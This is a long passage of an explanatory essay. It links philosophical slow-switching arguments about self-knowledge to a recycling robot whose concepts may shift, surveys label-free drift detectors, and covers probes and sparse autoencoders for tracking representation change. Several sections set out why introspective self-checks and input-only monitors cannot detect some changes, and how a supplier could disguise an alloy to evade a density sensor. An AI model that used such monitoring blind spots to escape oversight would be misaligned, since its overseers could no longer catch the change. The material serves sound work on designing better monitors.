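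A manager at the recycling plant could make the mistake Ludlow describes whenever she adds up the plant's records. Suppose the robot's concept referred to aluminium in January and to either metal by December, and the log shows 400 items a day in both months. If she adds the two months together, the total isn't a count of any one material, and nothing in the log would show her that the column heading had changed its meaning.

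Kraay remarks that Burge and Ludlow both rely on empirical claims about memory without giving scientific evidence for them. Jay Richardson similarly argues in *Slow switching and the psychology of memory* that everyone in the debate has overlooked what scientists have learned about memory. He proposes an account of what memories of past episodes represent, uses it to defend externalism against the memory argument, and hopes that this approach will replace armchair arguments. Whether human memory preserves old contents is therefore partly a question for psychology. Engineers can build a machine with either kind of memory. If the robot stores old scans and reclassifies them with its current network, its memory resembles Ludlow's. If it stores its original classifications, its memory is closer to Burge's. Neither design reveals a change unless something compares the old classifications with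 the new ones.

### Replacement or addition

The replies to the third premise depend on whether Oscar's new concept replaces the old one or exists alongside it. Many contributors assumed that it replaces the old one. Burge later said he had never meant this, and Boghossian found the reading on which Oscar keeps both concepts more interesting. Gibbons sees how contact with a new liquid could give someone a new concept, but not how it could remove an old one.

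Gibbons uses an example to show that one person can have two such concepts without realising it. A woman has two look-alike cousins named Vinnie, one on each side of her family. She has met both but thinks there is only one, and she mentally files everything she learns about either man in the same place. At dinner with her mother's relatives, she remembers one of them dancing at a wedding and says, "Vinnie sure can dance." The next week she says the same thing to her father's relatives, this time because she remembers the other cousin at a party. Gibbons argues that she refers to a different man each time because each remark comes from a memory of a different man, although her two thoughts are internally alike. Similarly, Oscar could be thinking of H₂O when he describes a childhood swim and of XYZ when he orders a drink.

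Oscar's new concept might also refer to either liquid, or there might be no fact about which he means. Heal shows how hard it can be to choose. Suppose Oscar says on Twin Earth that water is the only thing he drinks now, but that years ago he drank it with gin. The first half seems to be about XYZ and the second about H₂O, yet the comparison makes sense only if both are about the same liquid. One could start from either half and reinterpret the other to match.

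Replacement is easier to understand in a neural network than in a person. Retraining overwrites the weights, so the old way of sorting may no longer exist anywhere in the system unless somebody saved a copy. If only the world has changed, addition is at least conceivable. The robot would have a single aluminium direction, w, whose activity was about aluminium for some items and about the alloy for others, depending on their history. An engineer could not tell the two apart by inspecting w. Introspection fails in both cases, because after a replacement Oscar no longer has the old content to compare with the new, and after an addition he has both but treats them as one, as the woman in Gibbons's example does with her cousins.

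Gibbons argues that when Oscar is told about the switch, he gains two new concepts, one for each liquid, and keeps them apart when he reasons. If someone then asks whether he was thinking about water or about XYZ last year, his honest answer is "neither", because the question relies on a distinction he did not make at the time. He was certainly referring to one of the two liquids, but he has to investigate the world to find out which. Sanford Goldberg argues more generally, without relying on memory, that a person who realises her words have more than one live interpretation, and has no means of choosing between them, doesn't know what she is saying. Brueckner disputes this, arguing that she lacks only comparative knowledge. On either view, the robot in the plant cannot tell from a warning that the concept may have changed whether it actually has.

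### How common switches are

Some compatibilists reply that the case is too far-fetched to matter. A driver who sees a barn normally knows that it is a barn, even though she can't rule out that it is only a painted façade, because façades are rare. Ted Warfield and others argue that switches are equally remote possibilities for almost everyone, so people don't have to rule them out to know their own thoughts. Boghossian answered that one can always imagine a situation in which switches are a live possibility. Warfield replied that this shows only that externalism does not guarantee self-knowledge, not that the two are incompatible.

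Ludlow argued that switches are common. An American who moves to Britain may not notice that "chicory" and "endive" have swapped meanings. "Pragmatism" names different but similar doctrines in different philosophical circles, and people often move between those circles. Critics answer that such moves are too quick for a concept to adjust. Warfield added that even frequent switches would show only that people in the actual world lack knowledge of their own thoughts, since externalism and self-knowledge might still both hold in some other possible world. That may show that the two views are compatible, but it does little to help anyone who wants to know her own thoughts in the actual world. According to *Deference and Self-Knowledge*, many philosophers accept that where switches do occur, being unable to rule them out undermines self-knowledge.

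Ludlow's assumption seems to suit a system that many sites use and that engineers often retrain. Suppose, for illustration, that each monthly retraining has a 1% chance of changing what a goal concept refers to. The chance of at least one change in a year is then 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%. If 100 plants retrain their robots separately, we would expect a change at about 11 of them within the year. If all 100 use the same network and receive the same updates, there is an 11% chance of a change that affects every plant at once. The objection about quick changes is also weaker here, because retraining can alter a network in hours. Warfield's assumption is more reasonable for a frozen network in a plant whose suppliers never change.

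A monitor should be judged by whether it detects a switch when one happens, however rare switches are. A smoke alarm that stays quiet during a fire is useless, even if fires are rare. Knowing that switches are rare may justify confidence that none has occurred, but introspection adds nothing to that confidence.

### The robot's check on itself

Burge, Boghossian and their critics were writing about people, so applying their arguments to the recycling robot is an extrapolation. It requires only a routine that uses the robot's current concept of aluminium to check whether the robot is still pursuing aluminium, and the robot need not have thoughts about its own thoughts.

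Let Aₜ be the set of today's items that the current network classifies as aluminium. The robot keeps exactly these items. The routine calculates the share of kept items that count as aluminium under the current concept, which is |Aₜ ∩ Aₜ| / |Aₜ|. As long as the robot keeps at least one item, this share equals 1 whatever the network has learned. The robot would still pass the check if retraining had taught it to collect only steel lids.

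A check that can't fail is no evidence. Suppose an engineer thinks that there is a 5% chance that the referent has changed. The routine passes with certainty if it has changed and with certainty if it hasn't, so by Bayes' rule

P(changed | pass) = (1 × 0.05) / (1 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.95) = 0.05.

She is back where she started, and repeating the introspection would not help. Burge's self-verifying judgements have the same limitation. They are infallible because each judgement takes its content from the thought it is about, so they can't reveal that the content has changed.

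Gibbons's account also suggests that a check can fail only if it and the state it examines get their contents from different sources. For example, the engineers could save the original network and have it sort today's items too. If A₀ is the set of today's items that the saved network would keep, then |Aₜ ∩ A₀| / |Aₜ| is the share of the robot's choices that the saved network would also make, which can fall below 1.

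The table compares the checks in two situations. In the first, the alloy arrives and the network stays the same. In the second, there is no alloy, but retraining has led the robot to keep 20 more steel lids a day, for a total of 420 items, 392 of them aluminium.

| Check on the kept items | Alloy arrives | Robot keeps 20 more lids |
|---|---|---|
| Current network | 100% | 100% |
| Saved original network | 100% | 95% |
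| Laboratory test for aluminium | 90% | 93% |

Comparison with the saved network reveals the extra lids but not the alloy, because both networks receive the same scans. A disagreement between them can also be a false alarm. If the current network has correctly learned to accept cans with a matt black coating, the saved one will reject those too.

### Where the robot differs from Oscar

Oscar could leave his armchair and take a glass of the local liquid to a chemist, who would tell him that it was XYZ, and he might remember from school that water is H₂O. He is restricted to the armchair only because the philosophical question is about a special kind of self-knowledge, and the operators of a recycling plant have no reason to restrict a robot in the same way.

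Engineers can also store a copy of the robot's network and run it alongside the current version on the same items, as often as they like. Oscar, like any person, has no exact copy of his earlier self to judge what is in his glass today. With a stored copy, even on the replacement reading, the old concept can survive after the working robot has lost it. An externalist might add that the saved network's concept could also change after long exposure to the alloy, but the engineers only need to know which items the saved network accepts.

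A log of daily counts has the same defect as the self-check, because the robot's own concept produced every entry. Stored scans are more useful because both versions of the network can sort them again, but the scans can't be used to distinguish the alloy from aluminium. Researchers have begun to study whether language models can report on their own internal states, but such reports from the robot could not distinguish the two metals either.

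To detect such a change, the plant needs the metal itself. It could set aside a crate of items from before the first delivery and have a laboratory compare their composition with that of this week's items. The metal in the crate stays the same however often the engineers retrain the network. But the plant has to fill the crate before the change, when it has no particular reason to expect one.

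## When the world changes but the inputs look the same

Filling a crate and paying a laboratory take foresight and money. Companies that run a trained model usually first try a cheaper method, a program that compares incoming data with older data and raises an alarm when the two differ. Machine learning researchers call such changes "concept drift". The term is confusing here because "concept" refers to a statistical relationship in the data, not to anything inside a network. Suppose the plant installs such a program and freezes the robot's network, so that only the deliveries can change.

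### Real and virtual drift

Let X be the input a model receives and Y the correct label for it. For the robot, X is the scan of an item, and Y records whether a laboratory would find the item to be aluminium. The joint distribution at time t has two factors:

P_t(X, Y) = P_t(X) · P_t(Y | X)

The first factor, P(X), is how often each kind of scan occurs, and the second, P(Y|X), is the probability of each label for an item with a given scan. Concept drift is any change in the joint distribution. A change in P(X) is virtual drift, and a change in P(Y|X) is real drift. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) illustrates virtual drift with a weather model that is trained on autumn data and then receives winter data, although any given set of readings still indicates the same weather. Its example of real drift is a diagnostic model in use when a new strain of illness appears,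 so that familiar symptoms now indicate something else. Both changes can happen together. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) calls this mixture drift and reserves "real drift" for cases in which P(X) stays the same.

The alloy causes real drift in this strict sense. Excluding the eight lids, all 392 items with an aluminium-type scan were aluminium before the new deliveries, and 360 of the 392 are afterwards, so the probability of aluminium given such a scan falls from 1 to about 0.92. The plant still records 392 of these scans a day, so P(X) hasn't changed.

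That depends on the alloy replacing aluminium one for one. If the supplier had sent the 32 alloy containers on top of the usual deliveries, the number of aluminium-type scans would have risen to 424 a day, and a monitor could have detected the rise. But 32 extra pieces of real aluminium would have caused the same rise.

### Comparing two windows

A detector that works without labels typically compares a reference window of older inputs with a window of recent ones. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) describes four stages: selecting the data, summarising it, computing a difference, and converting the difference to a scale on which one can judge it.

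One widely used measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It needs a kernel, a function that scores how similar two inputs are. A common choice is k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²), which equals 1 for identical scans and approaches 0 as they grow apart; σ sets how quickly. If both windows come from the same distribution, a scan should be about as similar to scans in the other window as to scans in its own. For the robot, a test could run as follows:

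1. Take 500 scans from before the new contract as the reference window and the latest 500 as the current window.
2. Compute k for every pair among the 1,000 scans.
3. Add the average similarity within the reference window to the average within the current window, and subtract twice the average similarity across the two. The result estimates the square of the MMD.
4. Shuffle all 1,000 scans, deal them into two groups of 500 and compute the same quantity again. Do this 999 times.
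5. Count the shuffles whose result is at least as large as the original one, add 1 and divide by 1,000. This is the p-value.
6. Raise an alarm if the p-value is below a chosen threshold, such as 0.01.

The shuffles show how large a difference chance alone produces. If the original value exceeds all 999 of them, the p-value is 0.001.

Engineers can also train a classifier to tell the windows apart. They label every old scan −1 and every new one +1, fit the classifier on part of the data and test it on the rest. If it beats guessing, the windows differ. A detector called D3 does this with logistic regression and measures the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a random new scan gets a higher score than a random old one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Simpler tests, such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compare one measurement at a time and can miss a change in how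 measurements are related. For example, such a test finds no change if heavy items used to be shiny and are now dull, while the overall numbers of heavy and shiny items stay the same.

Hinder and colleagues show that a stream has drift if and only if the data and the time of observation are statistically dependent. A detector can therefore test for independence without splitting the data into windows. They call a detector universally valid if, given enough data, it is more likely to raise an alarm on any stream with drift than on any stream without it. Such detectors exist, although the amount of data they need varies with the stream. The result applies to whatever data the detector receives, so if the plant fed it pairs of scans and laboratory results, it could detect the alloy too.

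A plant that runs one test a day at a 5% threshold should also expect about 18 false alarms a year. With large samples, even trivial differences become statistically significant. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) cites a study of deployed supply-chain models in which every Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was highly significant, but none of the differences mattered in operation.

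### Watching the model

Hinder and colleagues advise against using a system's loss, a measure of how wrong its outputs are (such as the error rate), to detect drift in general, because loss and drift are only loosely connected. Monitoring loss may seem more direct to the plant manager, who wants to know whether the robot still works.

Two invented cases show that the error rate can stay the same when there is real drift and rise when there is none. Suppose the robot keeps equal numbers of two kinds of item, of which 90% and 80% are aluminium, so its error rate on them is 15%. If the two percentages swap, P(Y|X) has changed for every item but the error rate is still 15%, so someone watching only the error rate would miss the drift. Suppose instead that the robot errs on 2% of clean items and 20% of dirty ones, and that wet weather makes half the items dirty when none were before. The error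 rate rises from 2% to 11%, although each scan is as good a sign of aluminium as it was before. This would be a false alarm for anyone looking for real drift, though the manager might still find the warning useful.

Computing the error rate also requires labels. Without them, engineers monitor the distribution of the model's outputs or its confidence. *STUDD* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) uses a second model instead. It first trains a "teacher" on labelled data, then trains a "student" to reproduce the teacher's predictions on the same data. In use, both models receive each new input, and a standard change detector monitors how often they disagree, for example by adding up increases above the running average. The hope is that a change in P(Y|X) will make the two models disagree more often.

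This hope fails for the recycling robot, as the comparison with a saved network did, because both models receive the same scans. If they disagree about one aluminium can in fifty, they will disagree about alloy cans at the same rate. Cerqueira and colleagues note that a detector without labels can use only p(X). They still found that STUDD could detect drift in tests on 19 data streams, which is possible if the inputs in those streams changed along with the labels.

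### Why no statistic of the inputs can detect the alloy

A short proof covers all these monitors at once. Let X = (X₁, …, Xₙ) be the whole sequence of inputs, and let T be any function of it. Write P₀ for probabilities if no change occurs and P₁ for probabilities if the alloy arrives. Suppose the inputs have the same distribution either way. Then for any set A of possible results,

P₁(T(X) ∈ A) = P₁(X ∈ T⁻¹(A)) = P₀(X ∈ T⁻¹(A)) = P₀(T(X) ∈ A),

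where T⁻¹(A) is the set of input sequences for which T gives a result in A. The middle step is the assumption, and the outer steps only restate what it means for T to give a result in A. P(Y|X) appears nowhere, so it can change as much as it likes. If A contains the results that set off an alarm, the chance of an alarm with the alloy equals the chance of a false alarm without it. A monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate "detects" the alloy 5% of the time.

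T can be the MMD, the network's confidence, its hidden activations or the disagreement between student and teacher. It can involve random numbers and depend on labelled data from before the change, since that data is the same in both cases. The proof also covers retraining the network on its own outputs, because those outputs are functions of the inputs too.

However, the assumption applies to the whole sequence of scans, not just to each scan separately. If the supplier delivers the alloy in pallets of identical containers, the daily mix of scans may stay the same while similar scans begin to arrive in long runs. A monitor that compares neighbouring scans could detect these runs.

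Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, gives a version that also covers small changes in the inputs. It concerns monitors that pool a model's estimates of its own errors. Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates, the share of changes a monitor detects and the share of unchanged cases in which it stays silent. Let δ be the total variation distance between the two input distributions, which is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any event. Then

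best possible balanced accuracy ≤ ½(1 + δ).

With δ = 0, the limit is 50%, the same as tossing a coin. Sanderink does not claim this case is new. It follows from the textbook distinction between real and virtual drift.

The bound also shows that even a rare difference in the inputs can make a change detectable over time. Suppose one alloy can in a thousand gives a scan that aluminium never gives, and the rest match exactly. With 32 alloy cans a day, the chance of at least one telltale scan is about 3% on the first day, so no monitor can have a balanced accuracy above 52%. Over thirty days the chance rises to 62% and the limit to 81%, and within a year a telltale scan is practically certain. An operator would still have to recognise that one odd scan among thousands was worth investigating.

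### What the experiments add

Solozobov tested four label-free monitors on 1.37 million loans made between 2008 and 2018. A simple model learned from the 2008 loans, and the monitors then compared each later year with 2008. Two used the population stability index (PSI), which compares how two samples divide among a set of bins; the others tracked the uncertainty and confidence of the model's predictions. Solozobov altered the data in three ways, with these results for 2013:

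| Change to the data | Score PSI | Feature PSI | Entropy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.029 | 1.890 | 0.765 | 0.406 |
| Noise in borrowers' details | 1.211 | 1.944 | 0.736 | 0.380 |
| Same noise, and 20% of outcomes flipped | 1.211 | 1.944 | 0.736 | 0.380 |
| 25% of outcomes flipped, no noise | 1.029 | 1.890 | 0.765 | 0.406 |

Flipping a quarter of the outcomes, so that good borrowers were recorded as defaulters and vice versa, left every reading unchanged. This was expected because the monitors never receive the outcomes, and Solozobov presents the result as a check on the software. The first row, which involves no tampering, is more informative. Ordinary changes in lending had set off all four monitors by 2012, and they kept going off every year until 2018. The monitors correctly detected that borrowers had changed, but their readings were the same whether or not the link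 between borrowers' details and default had also changed.

Solozobov also suggests that disagreement among several models could reveal real drift when the inputs look normal. The proof rules this out for fixed models that receive the same inputs, and Sanderink lists such disagreement among the signals that the bound covers. Disagreement could help if one of the models had learned from newer labels.

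Sanderink checked the bound on small photographs in ten categories. A monitor that pooled the model's error estimates over 10,000 photographs reached an AUROC of 0.955 on photographs corrupted in ways such as blur. When only the labels changed and the photographs stayed the same, it reached exactly 0.5. On a model that ranks stocks, the same kind of monitor reached about 0.55 at identifying days when the ranking would fail. An index that used the stocks' later returns reached 0.72, but each result was available only after twenty trading days. The stock figures come from historical simulation on at most 100 companies, with a ranking model that missed its target in the final test period, so they are much weaker evidence than the theorem.

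In *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors* (2024), Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues tested seven detectors on eleven real data streams. According to Solozobov, their results confirm that fully unsupervised detectors miss a change in P(Y|X) unless P(X) also shifts.

A monitor can also miss a change in the data if its summary discards the difference. *Conformal Blindness* (Szabadváry, 2026) studies tests that turn each example into a p-value according to how well it fits a model's prediction. As long as the order of the examples doesn't matter, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the test checks for departures from evenness. In one illustration, the data jump to a completely separate cluster but the p-values stay even, so no test of this kind can detect the jump. The input distribution does change here, although Solozobov cites the paper as an example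 of inputs that keep their distribution. Comparing the two clusters directly would reveal the change at once, whereas comparing the robot's scans directly reveals nothing.

### Is drift detection ill-posed?

Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026), in *The Window Dilemma*, argue that drift detection is an ill-posed problem. A detector is supposed to compare the process that generates data now with the one that generated it earlier, but it can only compare averages over windows, so the choice of windows partly determines what drift it finds. On real streams, people usually don't know when drift occurred, so they can't check whether an alarm was right. Better model performance with a detector isn't proof that the alarms were right either, because every alarm triggers retraining, and retraining on recent data tends to help anyway.

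Gower-Winter and colleagues give the example of a measurement with a standard deviation of 1 whose mean rises by 1 every ten time steps. Suppose one item arrives at each step, for 100 items in total, so the mean is 0 for the first ten and 9 for the last ten. If the items are split into two windows, the windows' means are 0 and 5 for a split after ten items, 2 and 7 for a split after fifty, and 4 and 9 for a split after ninety. The windows do misrepresent the change, as Gower-Winter and colleagues say, because the gap between their means is 5 at all three splits and the true change from beginning to end is 9. But that gap is always more than ten standard errors wide, so any reasonable test would detect the drift, and they grant that a detector might.

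Splitting the data into two time windows can hide drift completely if the changes cancel. If the plant receives cans early in the week and foil later, two windows of one full week each will match. Hinder and colleagues report that the chance of choosing a split that hides drift entirely is essentially zero, though detecting drift with a split that almost hides it would presumably still take a lot of data. Testing whether data and time are independent is well defined and doesn't require choosing a split. So the argument shows that we shouldn't assume a window describes the present, but it doesn't show that a change in P(X) is undetectable.

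Checking alarms is a more serious difficulty. The plant can check an alarm for virtual drift by setting aside some scans from both periods and repeating the test on those, but more scans don't help to check an alarm for real drift.

Gower-Winter and colleagues also compared ways to keep classifiers accurate on eleven real or partly real data streams. On one called Rialto, a decision tree that learns item by item reached 27% accuracy. It reached 56% when the best detector triggered restarts from scratch, and 54% when it restarted every 60 items. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 81% when retrained at fixed intervals on all the data seen so far. When two specialised stream-learning methods had to update on the same schedule as the forest, the forest beat both on eight of the eleven streams.

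That is good evidence against using alarms to schedule retraining, at least when a company can retrain often. But all these methods learn from correct labels that arrive after each prediction. The recycling plant has no such labels, only the robot's own choices.

### When the standard moves too

On the first day with the alloy, the robot resembles the traveller in the slow-switching case, because the new substance produces the same inputs as the old one. The two cases differ in their standard of correctness. Real drift is a change in P(Y|X), the probability of a label given an input, and its definition assumes that the label keeps its meaning. None of the drift papers discusses what a network's concepts refer to, so this comparison is an inference from their definitions.

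Let Y₁ be "aluminium" and Y₂ be "aluminium or the alloy". When the deliveries begin, P(Y₁|X) for an aluminium-type scan falls from 1 to 0.92, while P(Y₂|X) stays at 1, so there is real drift only under the first label. If the concept's referent later widens to include the alloy, as it does on some theories, Y₂ becomes the correct label for the concept, and accuracy measured against it no longer shows any drift.

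So even a detector with perfect labels depends on where the labels come from. If the plant's staff supply them and have started calling the alloy "aluminium", the detector will report no problem.

The usual definition of real drift also doesn't distinguish a change in the world from a change in the standard for labeling it. Khan and Sadaoui mention both a new strain of illness and an update in medical knowledge as causes of real drift in a diagnostic model. A new strain changes what patients have, while an update in knowledge may change only what doctors call it, but P(Y|X) can shift by the same amount in both cases. A hospital would want to retrain the model after an update in knowledge, whereas after a new strain it might want to look for a new treatment.

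### A better sensor

The proof applies only to particular inputs, so the plant can avoid the problem by measuring something else. Suppose the alloy is mostly magnesium and has a density of about 1.8 grams per cubic centimetre, against 2.7 for aluminium. A scale and a camera that estimates volume would together give each item's density. Weight alone wouldn't be enough, because a thick can made of the alloy may weigh as much as a thin aluminium one.

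Even a crude instrument would be enough. Suppose its readings have a standard deviation of 0.2, and the plant flags every kept item that reads below 2.25, halfway between the two metals. This threshold would misclassify about 1.2% of items of either metal. Before the alloy arrives, the plant flags about five pieces of aluminium a day. On the first day of the alloy, it flags about 36 items, of which about 32 are alloy. Any of the window tests would detect this jump without anyone having to label items.

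Whether a change in the world counts as real or virtual drift depends partly on the sensors. With the scans alone, the alloy caused real drift, because the same scan came to indicate aluminium less reliably. Once density is part of the input, a light, shiny item almost certainly isn't aluminium and a heavier one almost certainly is, both before and after the first delivery. The main change is then in how often light items turn up, which is virtual drift.

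Some extra inputs are easy to add. The plant's delivery records contain the new supplier's name, and a monitor that received it along with the scans would register a change on the first morning. But it would also register a change whenever the plant took on an honest new supplier.

A sensor also protects only against look-alikes that differ in the property it measures, and the plant must choose the sensor before knowing what the next look-alike will be. Solozobov warns of fraud that deliberately keeps the inputs looking normal, and a dishonest metal supplier would have a reason to try it. The supplier could bring the number of flagged items back down to about five a day by adding a heavier metal until the alloy's density reached 2.7.

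## When further training or context changes the network's concepts

A density sensor protects the plant against some look-alikes, but only while the network stays the same. Suppliers bring out new packaging, so the engineers will eventually retrain the robot. Retraining shifts activations throughout the network, so almost any internal measurement will show a change, but it is harder to tell whether the robot still pursues the same metal.

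### An example with two numbers

Suppose the network represents each item with two activations. Aluminium cans give (3, 1), and everything else, including steel lids, gives (1, 3). The aluminium direction w is (1, 0) and the cut-off τ is 2. Cans score 3, so the robot keeps them, while lids score 1 and stay on the belt.

Retraining might rotate all the activations a quarter turn clockwise, so that (a, b) becomes (b, −a). The layers that use the activations learn at the same time, so w rotates with them and becomes (0, −1). Or retraining might leave w and the cans where they were but move lids with a certain lacquer to (3, 3).

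| | Before | Quarter turn | Lids move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium can | (3, 1) | (1, −3) | (3, 1) |
| Lacquered steel lid | (1, 3) | (3, −1) | (3, 3) |
| Aluminium direction w | (1, 0) | (0, −1) | (1, 0) |
| Scores of can and lid | 3 and 1 | 3 and 1 | 3 and 3 |
| Robot keeps | Can | Can | Both |
| Old probe reads as aluminium | Can | Lid | Both |

After the encoding rotates by 90 degrees, the robot still sorts the items on the belt exactly as before. This is representation drift without any sign of referent drift. However, a probe fitted to the old network now classifies lids as aluminium and cans as something else.

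When the network's representation of the lids changes, the encoding stays in place but different things activate it. The old probe classifies every item as the robot does, so comparing the two doesn't reveal that the robot has begun to collect steel. Theories of reference differ on whether such lids are errors or part of a new referent, just as they do on the alloy.

### How far encodings move

Researchers often track these changes with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. They call the list a dictionary and each direction in it a feature. Many features respond to something people can name, such as ladders or red paint.

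In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) fitted a dictionary to CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They then applied the dictionary unchanged to versions of CLIP that had been fine-tuned (trained further on a narrower task) on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. They used three measures. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how closely two networks' patterns of similarity between images match, with 1 for a complete match. Unexplained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the dictionary does not reproduce. Feature overlap is the share of the original model's features that remain after fine-tuning.

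| Version of CLIP | CKA with original | Unexplained variance | Feature overlap | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 68.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.40 | 1.28 | 0.19 | 81.3% |
| Average of original and fine-tuned weights | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 81.7% |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty on moving activations | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 82.8% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the old dictionary was worse than useless, since an unexplained variance above 1 means that it did worse than a trivial guess. The model meanwhile got much better at its task. It did slightly better still when a penalty held the activations almost still, so the large movement wasn't necessary for the improvement. (The accuracies in the second and third rows come from earlier papers.)

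Morelli and colleagues conclude that ordinary fine-tuning erased about 80% of the model's concepts, but their measurement doesn't quite show this. An old dictionary would also fail after a quarter turn like the robot's, even though no concepts were lost. Rotations don't affect CKA, so the CKA of 0.40 rules out a mere rotation, but a new dictionary might still have found many of the old concepts in another form. The model certainly lost some ability, as its accuracy on paintings, cartoons and other renditions of the same objects fell from 77.7% to 71.3%.

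Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, seems to move encodings much less. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *Capsule Lens*, define a concept's axis as the average direction of the activations for a fixed set of labelled examples. They trained Qwen2-VL, a model that takes both images and text, to answer questions about pictures, and tracked 1,000 visual concepts. The axes hardly moved except in the last layer, where the cosine distance from the original reached about 0.026, an angle of about 13°. They also trained the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B on 500 school mathematics problems, and most of the 18 concepts they followed barely changed at any layer. The clearest exception was the concept of a minute, whose examples drew closer together in the last layer tested.

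The visual result is weaker than it looks. Tang and colleagues also fitted a region around each concept's examples and measured how well it excluded other images. Qwen2-VL scored between 0.50 and 0.51, where 0.5 means the region is as likely to include other images as the concept's own. An axis that runs through the middle of nearly all the images could stay the same while the concept changed a great deal.

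*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used a different method and found a similarly small shift in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Separately fitted dictionaries number their features arbitrarily, so feature 12 in one does not correspond to feature 12 in another. Du and colleagues therefore fitted one dictionary per layer to activations pooled from the original model and all its later versions. The largest change in any feature's average activation was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, and most of the change was in about ten features. The features that became more active were mainly ones that marked formatting and the steps of an argument, while some that became less active had responded to the people, objects and units in the problems.

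Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, can appear to change a model slightly or drastically, depending on the measure. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) trained copies of the small language model Gemma 3 1B on four tasks. The cosine similarity between old and new activations never fell below 0.96. But when Chopra used a dictionary fitted to the original model to convert the same activations into lists of features, the similarity between the lists fell as low as 0.557. This lowest value came from a late layer after training on a task about whether one sentence follows from another.

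Chopra also reports that features "flip" between active and inactive, but this result comes from an indirect test rather than a direct comparison of the two models. Chopra found the main directions in which fine-tuning had moved the activations, pushed the original model's activations a short way along them, and counted the features that switched on or off. For each direction that caused unusually many flips, the analysis kept only the ten features that flipped most often, so the published totals of 10, 20, 30 and 50 are ten times the number of such directions. Chopra infers that safety training disrupts early layers more than late ones because the totals are 30 and 10 flipped features, but these totals represent three directions in the early layers and one in the late layers.

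### Why the measures disagree

The robot's two activations show how far apart the measures can be. Suppose 1,000 items pass on the belt, 400 of them aluminium, and that 20 lids move to (3, 3) in the second kind of retraining. For tables X and Y of old and new activations, with one row per item and each column's average subtracted, the usual linear form of CKA is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The results are:

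| Measure | Quarter turn | 20 lids move |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between old and new w | 0 | 1 |
| Average cosine between an item's old and new activations | 0 | 0.998 |
| CKA | 1 | 0.98 |
| Items the robot treats differently | 0 | 20 |

The first two measures give their worst scores when the robot's choices stay the same and nearly perfect scores when it starts to collect steel. CKA does better because it ignores the rotation, but few engineers would investigate a value of 0.98. Averaging over the whole belt also dilutes any change that affects only a few items.

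Cosine similarity can also stay high because every activation vector contains a large component unrelated to the concept. Suppose this component is 10, and a smaller one is +1 if the concept is present and −1 if it is absent. Reversing the concept completely turns (10, 1) into (10, −1), but the cosine between these two vectors is still 99/101, or 0.98. Something like this may explain part of Chopra's result, because a dictionary can separate the small component from the large one.

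Dictionaries can also exaggerate change, because they set weak features to zero, either below a threshold or by keeping only the strongest few. If two features have activations of 1.01 and 1.00 and the dictionary keeps only the stronger, a tiny shift can change which one it keeps. This probably helps explain why Morelli and colleagues found a third of the features replaced in a model whose activations had hardly changed.

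These numbers all compare activations with other activations, or with directions derived from activations. None of them measures reference, because the calculations don't include the metal on the belt. Tang and colleagues come closest because their concepts start from labelled examples. But those labels stay fixed, so their method can show that the encoding of the examples has moved, but not that the model has begun to apply the concept to something else.

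### Comparing the old network with the new one

Engineers can learn more by combining several tests, provided that they kept a copy of the old network:

1. Apply the old probe to the new network's activations. If it fails, the concept may have moved, disappeared or changed.
2. Fit a new probe to the new activations with the original labelled examples. If it succeeds, the information is still there in a form that a simple classifier can use.
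3. Run both networks on the same items and fit a map from the new activations to the old ones. Then apply the old probe to the mapped activations.
4. Change the concept's activation in each network and compare the effects on behaviour.

The third step typically uses an affine map, which multiplies the new activations by a matrix A and adds a constant vector c. The engineers choose A and c to minimise

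Σᵢ ‖A h_new(xᵢ) + c − h_old(xᵢ)‖²,

where h_old(xᵢ) and h_new(xᵢ) are the two networks' activations for item xᵢ. This takes no labels. In the case of the quarter turn, the map simply turns the activations back, and the old probe works again.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) shows how quickly the first step can fail. Probes fitted to a model that was still in training fell to nearly chance accuracy within 1,500 further training steps. An affine map fitted without labels restored their usual performance in all nine cases. A rotation alone undid only about half the drift, and full recovery also required stretching or skewing the activations along some 16 to 64 directions. Dingeto cites concurrent work in which Duan reports the same decay and repair in language models with 2 and 7 billion parameters.

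The second step can distinguish a concept that has moved from one that has been lost. In another of Dingeto's experiments, training pulled a model's activations towards an approximate reconstruction of themselves. Newly fitted probes were then less accurate too, which suggests that the information was gone. The model predicted text as well as before, so anyone monitoring only its performance would have missed the loss.

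A map can recover the old activations even when the robot's goal has changed. In the case where the lids move, the map (a, b) → (4 − b, b) sends every item's new activations back exactly to its old ones. Applied through this map, the old probe accepts cans and rejects lids, just as it did before retraining, but the robot now puts both into the bin. The repaired probe shows that the network still contains enough information to tell cans from lids, although the robot's goal no longer uses that information. An engineer would notice the change only by comparing the repaired probe's output with what the robot keeps. This amounts to the comparison with a saved network, with extra steps, and it can't reveal the alloy either.

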